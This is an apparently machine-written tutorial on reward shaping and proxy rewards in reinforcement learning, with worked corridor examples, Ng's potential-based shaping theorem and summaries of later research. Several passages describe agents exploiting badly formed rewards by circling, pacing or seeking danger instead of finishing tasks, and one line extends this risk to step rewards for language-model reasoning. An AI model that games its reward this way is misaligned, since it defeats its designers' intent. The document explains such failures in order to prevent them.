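# Reward shaping and proxy rewards: training with a known true reward and inferring an unknown one

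## Two situations: the true reward is known, or only a proxy is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. By choosing the reward, the designer decides what the agent will learn to do. Designers often train an agent on a reward that differs from the measure by which they would judge the result, for one of two reasons. In one situation, a computer can evaluate the measure, but the agent learns slowly from it, for instance because the reward comes only at the end of a long task. The designer then adds reward terms that guide the agent along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In the other situation, nobody has written the measure down, so the designer writes a proxy, an attempt at the measure that may be wrong. A reward function with extra terms looks the same in both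 situations, which is one reason people confuse them.

### Rewards, policies and returns

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent and its environment interacting in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the environment's current state and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a real number, and faces a new state. The mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps for which the agent plans. The paper calls a Markov decision process without its reward function a world model, which specifies what would happen after each action but not which outcomes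 are good.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There can be several optimal policies.

The running example has four places in a row: A, B, C and Goal. At each step the agent moves one place left or right, except that a left move at A leaves it at A. The run ends at Goal. The true reward is 1 on the step that enters Goal and 0 on every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking directly from A to Goal takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. The return for walking directly to Goal is 0.9 from B and 1 from C. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A and then directly to Goal arrives on its fifth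 step, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The detour lowers the return only because of discounting. If γ were 1, every route that reaches Goal would have a return of 1.

This reward specifies the task correctly, but an agent that begins with random moves gets no information from it until it first reaches Goal. That takes twelve steps on average in the short corridor. In a corridor a hundred steps long, it takes about ten thousand, because the expected time grows with the square of the length. A shaping reward is an extra term, such as a small bonus for each step towards Goal, that the designer adds to the reward to shorten this wait.

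The true reward is the reward function the designer would use to judge the result, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is a written or learned function that stands in for it. The idea of a true reward assumes that some reward function can express what the designer wants. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, and then show tasks for which it fails, such as "always go in the same direction". In this task, always going left and always going right are both acceptable, but mixing the two is not. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can make both acceptable policies optimal only if left and right are equally good in every state, and then the mixtures are optimal as well. The designer can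 fix this by adding the previous move to the state. Most work on shaping and on inferring rewards assumes that such fixes are available.

### A test

The true reward is known if a program could compute it for any behaviour, including behaviour nobody foresaw, and the designer would accept whatever behaviour maximises the written reward before any hints are added, however odd it looks. The remaining problem is then learning speed. If the designer would reject some of the behaviours that maximise the written reward, that reward is only a proxy. The problem is then how to specify the reward, and faster learning only produces the unwanted behaviour sooner.

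In chess, the designer knows the true reward. The slides by Abel and Herrmann give it as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and a player who wins with strange moves has still won. The slides then add "breadcrumbs": 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. These make rewards more frequent but can also change the optimal behaviour. Ignoring discounting, an agent that captures eight pawns, two bishops and the queen and then draws collects 1.7, while a quick checkmate without captures earns 1. The designer can tell that the agent has gone wrong by checking the result of the game. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form that added rewards must take to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

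Many rewards that resemble the one in chess fail on the second question. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* holds that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win or loss in games and profit in finance. A program can compute profit, but hardly any firm would accept every trading policy that maximises it, including those that involve fraud or ruinous risk. Profit is therefore a natural reward only if the designer has already restricted the agent to lawful and tolerable trades. The entry's claim is safe for games, because their rules define success, but outside games a designer has to check that every policy that maximises the reward would be acceptable.

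The answer also depends on where the agent will run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target over lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. On every lawn where she tests the robot, she would be content with any behaviour that maximises this reward. When the robot later encounters lava, the perception system classifies it meaninglessly, so the resulting reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. Alice's true reward penalises lava, but she left it out of the written reward because it never came up, and testing on lawns could not have exposed the difference.

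### The reward design problem

The choice that Alice faced has a formal statement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a reward design problem by four things:

- r\*, the true reward function;
- M̃, a world model, which stands for the environment in which the designer expects the agent to run;
- R̃, a set of proxy rewards from which the designer can choose;
- π(· | r̃, M̃), a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each course of behaviour when the agent runs in M̃ with the proxy reward r̃.

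The designer's task is to pick the r̃ in R̃ for which the agent's behaviour has the highest expected value under r\*. The proxy matters only through the behaviour it produces, so r̃ need not resemble r\*.

The corridor shows why the definition needs a model of the agent. Suppose the candidate set contains two rewards, the true one and a second that gives 0.1 for entering B, 0.2 for entering C and 1 for entering Goal. Consider first an agent that can look only one step ahead. Under the true reward, it sees 0 on both sides at A and at B, so it wanders. Under the second reward, it sees a higher reward on the right at every place, so it walks directly to Goal and achieves the full true return of 0.81, which makes the second reward the correct choice for this agent.

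If the agent instead plans without limit, it never enters Goal under the second reward. The direct walk earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.09, but stepping back and forth between B and C forever earns 0.28 in each round trip, discounted by 0.81 from one trip to the next, for a total of 0.28 / 0.19, or about 1.47. The agent's true return is therefore 0, and the designer should have chosen the true reward for it. Whether a proxy is a good choice always depends on the agent and the environment, and the answer can change when either of them changes.

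### Limited agents and limited designers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the reward design problem to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues were studying a different problem. They wanted to explain why evolution made animals find play and exploration rewarding, when an animal's fitness is its reproductive success and neither activity produces offspring directly. Their definition starts with an agent A, a space of reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function F that scores an entire lifetime of behaviour. The optimal reward function is the one in that space that maximises expected fitness when A learns from it. The space must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards A directly according to F, so by definition the optimal reward never does worse than the fitness-based one. The interesting question is how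 often it does better.

In an earlier example, from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one unit of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry and none for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They compared 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent ate too rarely. An agent with unlimited foresight would have worked out for itself that drinking makes eating possible. This agent had only one lifetime to learn, and the thirst penalty rewarded drinking directly, so it did not have to discover that link first.

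Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested that explanation by giving agents specific limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for worms. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it, and doesn't remember where it has looked. The designer's true reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The table gives the average true reward per step over 200,000 steps and 200 trials.

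| Agent | True reward per step |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, trained on the true reward | 0.0000086 |
| Limited agent, trained on the best internal reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

With the true reward, the limited bird did about 700 times worse than chance. The better reward also gave it credit for actions it had not taken recently from the same place, and weighted this far more heavily than the worm. This made the bird search systematically and brought it to about 65 per cent of the level of the agent without the limitation. In a companion experiment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it could see the worm. Reaching food never required planning more than eight steps ahead, and once the bird could plan at least that far, no substitute reward improved on the true one.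 Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that the case for a different reward therefore weakens as agents improve. These are tiny simulated worlds, so the size of the gains is little guide to other tasks, but the argument that limited agents can benefit from a different reward does not depend on that size.

In all of these experiments, the researchers could compute fitness exactly. They deliberately used rewards that differed from it, and kept one only if it raised measured fitness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their work as the alternative case, in which the designer is limited and the proxy differs from the true reward because designers make mistakes. Their inverse reward design problem uses the four-part definition above, but the true reward, r\*, is unknown. The task is to infer it from the proxy, the environment for which the designer wrote the proxy,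 and the agent model.

A written reward that differs from the true one therefore calls for opposite responses, depending on why it differs. If the difference helps a limited agent learn, the designer should keep it. But if it arose because the designer couldn't fully specify the true reward, it is an error, and an agent that follows the written reward literally will act on it. A stronger agent needs less help and will usually exploit errors more thoroughly. Both limits can also occur together, in which case the written reward contains useful hints and mistakes, and nobody can yet tell which are which.

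### Adding to a reward and replacing it

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that revise the training signal during learning and sorts them by how they relate to the task reward R. Reward shaping in the strict sense adds a term F, so the agent trains on R + F, but the designer evaluates it on R alone. Reward replacement trains the agent on a substitute, such as a model of human preferences or a reward program written by a language model. Two related kinds of method fall outside both categories. One reassigns the existing reward across time steps or goals, and the other leaves the reward as it is and changes something else, such as how the agent explores. Bahrpeyma says that this classification is his own and not established usage.

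Which guarantees apply depends on whether the designer adds a shaping term F to the reward R or replaces R. The shaping theorems compare the optimal policies for R + F with those for R, so they require an R. Bahrpeyma writes that for a replacement, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless some explicit construction links the substitute to that task.

Replacing the true reward R with a substitute r̃ can always be written as adding to it, since r̃ = R + (r̃ − R), but a designer can write out the added term r̃ − R only if R is available. The designer can then check whether that term has a safe form. Without R the check is impossible, and r̃ − R is only a name for the unknown error. Replacing the reward therefore doesn't prove that there is a specification problem. The rewards for the thirsty agent were also replacements, and they were harmless because the researchers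 scored every one of them by fitness.

### When the true reward is expensive to measure

In a common middle case, the true reward exists and someone can measure it, but only rarely or with a lot of time or effort. A physician may have to wait five years to establish whether a treatment helped, and an expert may need a day to judge whether a long report is sound. Bahrpeyma's term "reference criterion" fits such cases. It means an external measure against which the designer assesses the training signal, such as the intended task criterion, a held-out evaluator or human judgement, and it need not be a reward function.

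This case differs from sparse reward, though the two are easily confused. The corridor's reward is sparse because it is 0 almost everywhere, but a program can easily compute it at every step, and the zeros are correct. When the true reward is hard to measure, most behaviour gets no score at all, so the agent has to train on something else. The designer can measure the true reward only occasionally, to choose between candidate rewards or to detect when a proxy is rewarding the wrong behaviour.

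How much a designer can learn by measuring the true reward depends on how hard each measurement is to obtain. The search over 3,240 candidate rewards for the thirsty agent used lifetimes of 75,000 steps. One lifetime per candidate would take 243 million steps, and the search averaged over many. This is practical in a simulator. When the measurements come from patients or expert readers, a designer may get only a few hundred in total, all of behaviour the agent has already produced, and must rely on the proxy for everything else.

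## Adding hints without changing the optimal policy

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of reward shaping. An agent had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Learning both at once was hard, so in their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

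The same thing happens in the corridor if the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards Goal and nothing for steps away from it. An agent that walks directly from A earns 0.5, 0.5 and then 1.5 on entering Goal, so its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. An agent that paces between A and B earns 0.5 on every second step forever, for a return of 0.5 / 0.19, or about 2.63. Walking to C and then pacing between B and C earns even more, about 2.87. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never reaches Goal. Any bonus for intermediate progress carries this risk, including rewards for single steps of a language model's reasoning.

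The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for steps away from Goal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses of the wrong form and worked out exactly how large the penalty must be.

### The theorem and its proof

Their method starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

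F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The theorem states that R + F then has exactly the same optimal policies as R, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

To see why, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with every later potential except the last. The whole sum collapses to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and the last potential disappears with it as long as the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the return under R + F equals the return under R minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot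 influence where it starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. (If γ is 1, Ng and colleagues also require that every policy eventually reaches an end state.)

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps left, so it is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at Goal. The shaping reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 for the step from A to B, 1.1 for the step from B to C, and 1 for the step into Goal, which also earns the true reward of 1. Walking from A to Goal is therefore worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81. Pacing between A and B earns 1.2 on the way out and −0.7 on the way back, so each round trip is worth 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and pacing forever is worth 0.57 / (1 − 0.81) = 3.00. Without shaping, walking was worth 0.81 and pacing was worth 0. Shaping raises both values by 3, which is −Φ(A), so walking is still better by 0.81.

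The pacing agent still gains shaping reward on each round trip, as in the bicycle example. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that potential-based shaping rules out any net benefit from a cycle. This is true if γ is 1, because the shaping rewards around a loop then add up to zero. With discounting, an agent that takes L steps from s back to s earns −(1 − γᴸ)Φ(s), which is positive wherever the potential is negative. An agent that stands still at A by moving left earns 0.3 on every step. These gains do no harm because the walking agent collects just as much shaping reward in total: 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.00. Under the progress bonus, the pacing agent collected 2.63 and the walking agent only 1.36.

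### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential form, then for some transition probabilities and some true reward, an agent that maximises R + F ends up with a suboptimal policy. A designer who doesn't know the task therefore can't guarantee that such an F preserves the optimal policy, though it may do so in a particular task.

For example, a progress bonus of 0.2 does not have the potential form, but it is harmless in the corridor. With this bonus, walking from A is worth 1.35 and the best way of pacing is worth 1.15. If the true reward for entering Goal were 0.5 instead of 1, the same bonus would make pacing optimal. A designer who knows the task well enough to rule out such cases can safely use hints of other forms, but could often use that knowledge to compute a good policy directly.

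The theorem implies that optimal behaviour alone is not enough to identify a reward, because that behaviour is the same whichever potential the reward contains.

### Runs that end

The proof needs a potential of 0 in the final state, and a designer can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the designer lowers every potential in the corridor by 2, to −5, −4, −3 and −2. The differences between places stay the same, but walking to Goal is now worth 4.35 and pacing is worth 5.00, so the agent paces. The leftover term, 0.9³ × (−2), or about −1.46, acts as a penalty for finishing. If the run continued after the agent reached Goal, the agent would earn small shaping rewards for staying there that would exactly cancel the penalty. The program stops the run at Goal, so the agent never receives them.

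*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the worthless state and 100 + 10γ for entering the good one, so it chooses the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1). Grześ had earlier proposed paying no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the leftover term then contains the potential of the state before the last.

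His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever a run stops, even if it stops because of a time limit. A state that comes last in one run can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue past it. The leftover term also matters when several agents learn together. Shaping should then preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, but a non-zero final potential can add a new one.

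Planning is the exception. An agent that looks only k steps ahead compares plans by their rewards up to that point plus the leftover term, γᵏΦ(s_k), so the potential stands in for the rewards beyond its horizon. Grześ accepts that planners need this term. It is how shaping helps the one-step agent from the previous section, which wandered under the true reward. With the potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0, the agent's shaped reward is 1.2 for moving right and 0.3 for moving left, so it walks to Goal.

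### Potentials as starting guesses

All potentials preserve the optimal policies, but some help the agent much more than others. Ng and colleagues point out that the ideal potential of a state is its optimal value, the best expected return from that state. In the corridor these values are 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. If the designer uses them as potentials, the true reward and the shaping reward add up to 0 for every step towards Goal and to less than 0 for every other step. The agent can then find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

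Designers usually don't know the optimal values before training, so in practice they use a rough estimate of them as the potential. Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise went in a random direction. Their estimate was the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half of that value, and a second task in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. Good potentials reduced learning time substantially.

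Wiewiora showed what a potential does in Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared a learner that starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

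On the first step, the shaped learner corrects its Q-value in proportion to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other learner makes the same correction because its Q-values start at Φ, which puts γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) into its update. By induction, the corrections stay equal as long as both learners have the same experiences, so their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, and most learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so the two behave identically.

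For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, a potential is only an initial guess about how good each state is. Wiewiora recommends writing that guess directly into the table, and sees a separate role for shaping rewards mainly when states are continuous and can't be listed in a table. He also warns that if the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In a deterministic environment, values that are too high keep this time polynomial.

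### How an offset changes learning speed

The corridor potentials of −3, −2 and −1 are the kind of guess that can slow learning. Suppose a learner starts with all its estimates at zero and happens to move left at A first. It earns 0.3, so its estimate for moving left rises above its estimate for moving right, which is still 0. It then keeps moving left at A, except when it makes a random exploratory move.

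Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive conditions that avoid such traps. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below. Steps to a higher potential should therefore earn more than this threshold, and other steps should not. If Q₀ is 0, the threshold is also 0. The table gives the shaped reward, which includes the true reward, for each step in the corridor under three choices of potential for A, B and C. Goal always has potential 0.

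| Step | Φ = −3, −2, −1 | Φ = 0, 1, 2 | Φ = 0, ⅓, ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B to C | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| C to Goal | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| B to A | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| C to B | −0.80 | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Left at A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the potentials to 0, 1 and 2 removes the reward for standing still, but the step into Goal now gives a reward of −1, so success at first looks bad to the learner. With potentials of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, the reward for every step has the right sign. These smaller values work because Müller and Kudenko's conditions require potentials between 0 and the goal reward in a task like this one. The optimal policy is the same under all three choices.

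If the initial Q-values (Q₀) or the ordinary step rewards are not zero, they propose adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This raises the reward for every ordinary step by b, which should equal (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the true reward for an ordinary step. They tested the formula on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a limit of 250 steps per run, and initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. For each initial value, only the b from the formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.

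When a penalty of 1 per step replaced the goal reward, the prescribed offset was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, but not for every agent. The offset made the potentials strongly negative, so their return to 0 at the end of an episode gave a large bonus, even when the episode timed out. Some agents learned to revisit the place where an earlier episode had timed out, while the others learned the task very quickly.

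The offset also matters for agents with neural networks, whose initial Q-values a designer cannot easily set. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Agents solved the task reliably only when the offset b was 0 or 1, and the best policies came from b = 1, which compensates for the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, offsets of zero or below sped up learning, while positive offsets left performance close to zero.

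### Potentials that change, and arbitrary advice

A designer may want to improve a potential while the agent is learning. The early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived at s and s′. The arrival times matter. Suppose Φ(B) is 1 when the agent enters B, so that it earns 0.9 from this term, and the designer then lowers Φ(B) to 0. If the formula used the new value when the agent leaves, nothing would cancel the 0.9. With the value from the time of arrival, the sum still telescopes. The equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds, however, because no single starting table can reproduce a potential that changes.

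Many hints do not come as potentials. A human expert might want to reward certain actions, such as moving right or down in a grid. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. It builds on an extension of shaping in which potentials depend on actions as well as states. Shaping then lowers the value of each action by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. The method learns Φ during training as the long-run value of the negated advice. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back.

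Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in this argument. The agent has to add back the current Φ, which is no longer zero. Without this correction, once Φ has settled, the agent in effect maximises the true reward plus the raw advice, as in the circling bicycle example. They showed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help.

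The correction restored the guarantee, and agents found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions, so adding the latest Φ back discourages the agent from taking them.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed fading the advice out. The agent learns Q-values from the true reward alone and keeps a separate estimate of the value of the advice. It chooses actions by the sum of the two, with a weight on the advice that falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. By the end of training the agent uses only the Q-values, so the advice cannot change the optimal policy. This worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid, and good advice also sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers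 chose the fading schedule for each case by its results. The best one lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess how quickly to fade it.

### Hints that depend on the action

Fading out hints is also a problem in tasks where the agent needs them. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. Their baseline was random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus can change the optimal policy, and agents trained with it tend to seek out danger.

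Some earlier methods keep such bonuses from changing the optimal policy by deducting them later. One method deducts the total in a single penalty at the end of the game. Because of discounting, this penalty must be very large to cancel an early bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps takes a final penalty of about 23,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained this way never scored a point. Deducting each bonus one step later worked better, but these agents still did significantly worse than the baseline. Agents whose bonus faded to zero by the middle of training began well, lost performance as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

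Forbes and colleagues instead change the bonus only when it would alter which actions are best. Their method keeps separate estimates of the value of game points and the value of exploration bonuses. Suppose the current policy is expected to earn 10 from points and 3 from bonuses, for a total of 13. An action expected to earn 8 from points and 7 from bonuses is worse at the actual game, but the agent would prefer it because its total is 15. The method then deducts slightly more than 2, so that the total falls just below 13. If a low bonus would make a good action look bad, the method adds the difference.

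The total of the resulting hints depends on what the agent does, which a potential does not allow. This is compatible with the converse proved by Ng and colleagues because the correction uses estimates of the values in the particular task. The proof of the guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate, or at least converge, and that training settles only on policies that no small change would improve.

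All three versions of the method scored higher on average than the plain bonus, which was the baseline. The difference was statistically significant only for the version that phased the correction in gradually as the estimates improved (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). One significant result among several comparisons in a single game is modest evidence of an improvement. The evidence against fading the bonus out in this game is stronger, since all three versions beat that method with p-values below 0.0001.

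### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task, so researchers have looked for ways to produce one automatically. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a window or a microwave, with a true reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position. During training, a vision-language model received pairs of images and a short description of the goal, and chose the image that showed more progress. A second, smaller model learned from these choices to score each image, and the researchers mapped the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and used it as the potential.

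The model's choices were not very accurate. On 10,000 comparisons per task, its accuracy ranged from 47.7 per cent for opening a drawer to 75.3 per cent for the microwave. Always picking the first image would have scored 49.5 per cent. On four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of its answers.

Even so, agents with the learned potential did better than agents with only the true reward on all five tasks in the main comparison, with five runs per method. Müller and Kudenko also tested an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the true reward. It did about as well on two of the tasks, but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. Both methods use the same kind of unreliable judgement. The potential-based version can slow learning, but it cannot make a wrong result optimal, because the true reward still determines the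 optimum.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set, and ran each setting 20 times. When most labels were wrong, the potential steered agents away from the goal, and at first they tended to do worse than agents without shaping. They still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may make agents explore more efficiently. Agents learned clearly faster once labels were at least 60 per cent accurate.

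### Before the optimum

In all of this work, the guarantee covers only which policies are optimal under the shaped reward, not when an agent will find one or what it will do until then. The agents that kept returning to the site of an old time-out also had an unchanged optimal policy, but a designer who stopped training after 250,000 steps would have ended up with agents that never reached the goal. A physical robot can also do damage while it learns, and a misleading potential can increase that damage.

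Shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Ng and colleagues observe. In the proof, every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so a policy whose shaped return is within 0.1 of the best is also within 0.1 of the best under the true reward. This helps only if the designer can tell that the agent is close to the optimum. A high shaped return is not enough to show that, since the pacing agent in the corridor earns 3.00 out of a possible 3.81 without achieving anything.

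The guarantee also assumes that the agent receives exactly the reward in the formula. Modern training programs often reuse stored experiences, rely on learned value estimates and rescale rewards, and Bahrpeyma treats the question of when the guarantee still holds in these programs separately. Stored experiences are a problem when the potential changes, because their shaping rewards were calculated from the old potential. Müller and Kudenko's system recalculates these rewards after each update.

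Limiting the size of rewards, a common way to stabilise training, can break the guarantee even with a fixed potential. In the corridor with potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0, suppose the training program caps every reward at 1. Walking from A then earns 1 on each of its three steps, so its value falls from 3.81 to 2.71. Standing still at A still earns 0.3 per step and is worth 3.00, so the optimal policy at A is now to stay there.

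## Searching for a better training reward when success can be measured

Potential-based shaping allows only one form of hint, but the designer doesn't have to check what the agent does with it. A designer who can compute the true reward can instead train agents on rewards of any form, score each agent by the true reward, and keep the training reward that produced the best agent. That reward may have quite different optimal policies from the true reward.

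The search has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on a candidate reward. The outer loop adds up the true reward that the resulting agent collects and uses this score to choose the next candidate. Let θ be the numbers that define a candidate reward, such as the sizes of its bonuses, and let π_θ be the behaviour of an agent that trains on it. The outer loop looks for

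θ\* = argmax_θ J(θ), where J(θ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | π_θ].

R₁, R₂ and so on are the true rewards at each step. Some researchers use the average true reward per step instead of the discounted sum. Others use the total true reward over the agent's lifetime, so learning quickly also raises the score.

In the corridor, the outer loop would select the reward with bonuses for entering B and C when the agent looks one step ahead, and the true reward when the agent plans without limit. The designer wouldn't need to understand why the other reward fails in each case.

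When a search compares thousands of candidate rewards over a few runs each, the top score is partly luck, which can distort the choice. In their experiment on planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched with runs of 10,000 steps and then measured the winning reward again over 200,000 steps and 200 trials.

### Learning before there is anything to gain

After their experiment with a hungry and thirsty agent, Singh and colleagues ran one in which the best reward encouraged something like play. The agent moved around a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step, while the box was half open. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

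In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The researchers searched over 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 on most steps when the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. This small difference taught the agent to open boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, it immediately began eating at nearly its full rate, whereas an agent with the best fitness-based reward first had to learn that boxes contained food.

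Lidayan, Dennis and Russell offer a theory that helps explain this result. They treat the agent's knowledge as part of its state, and divide the value of a state into the value of the information gathered and the prior value of the agent's physical situation. In these terms, opening an empty box brings no food but gives the agent useful knowledge. The theory also covers bonuses that go wrong, such as a curiosity reward that keeps an agent watching random pictures on a television. The outer loop would discard that reward, because an agent that keeps watching television scores badly on the task.

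### Making up for a wrong model

An agent can also do badly on the true reward because its model of the environment is wrong. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird that learned such a model and planned without a depth limit. In one world, the bird's sensor could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. When the bird trained on the true reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In a second world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position, so the bird kept trying to push through the wind.

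The researchers searched over rewards with three parts: one for eating a worm, one for actions the bird had rarely tried, and one for places where its predictions kept failing. The best rewards heavily penalized the places where predictions kept failing, and the bird learned to take the longer route. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

| Training reward | Dark room | Fan |
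|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| True reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

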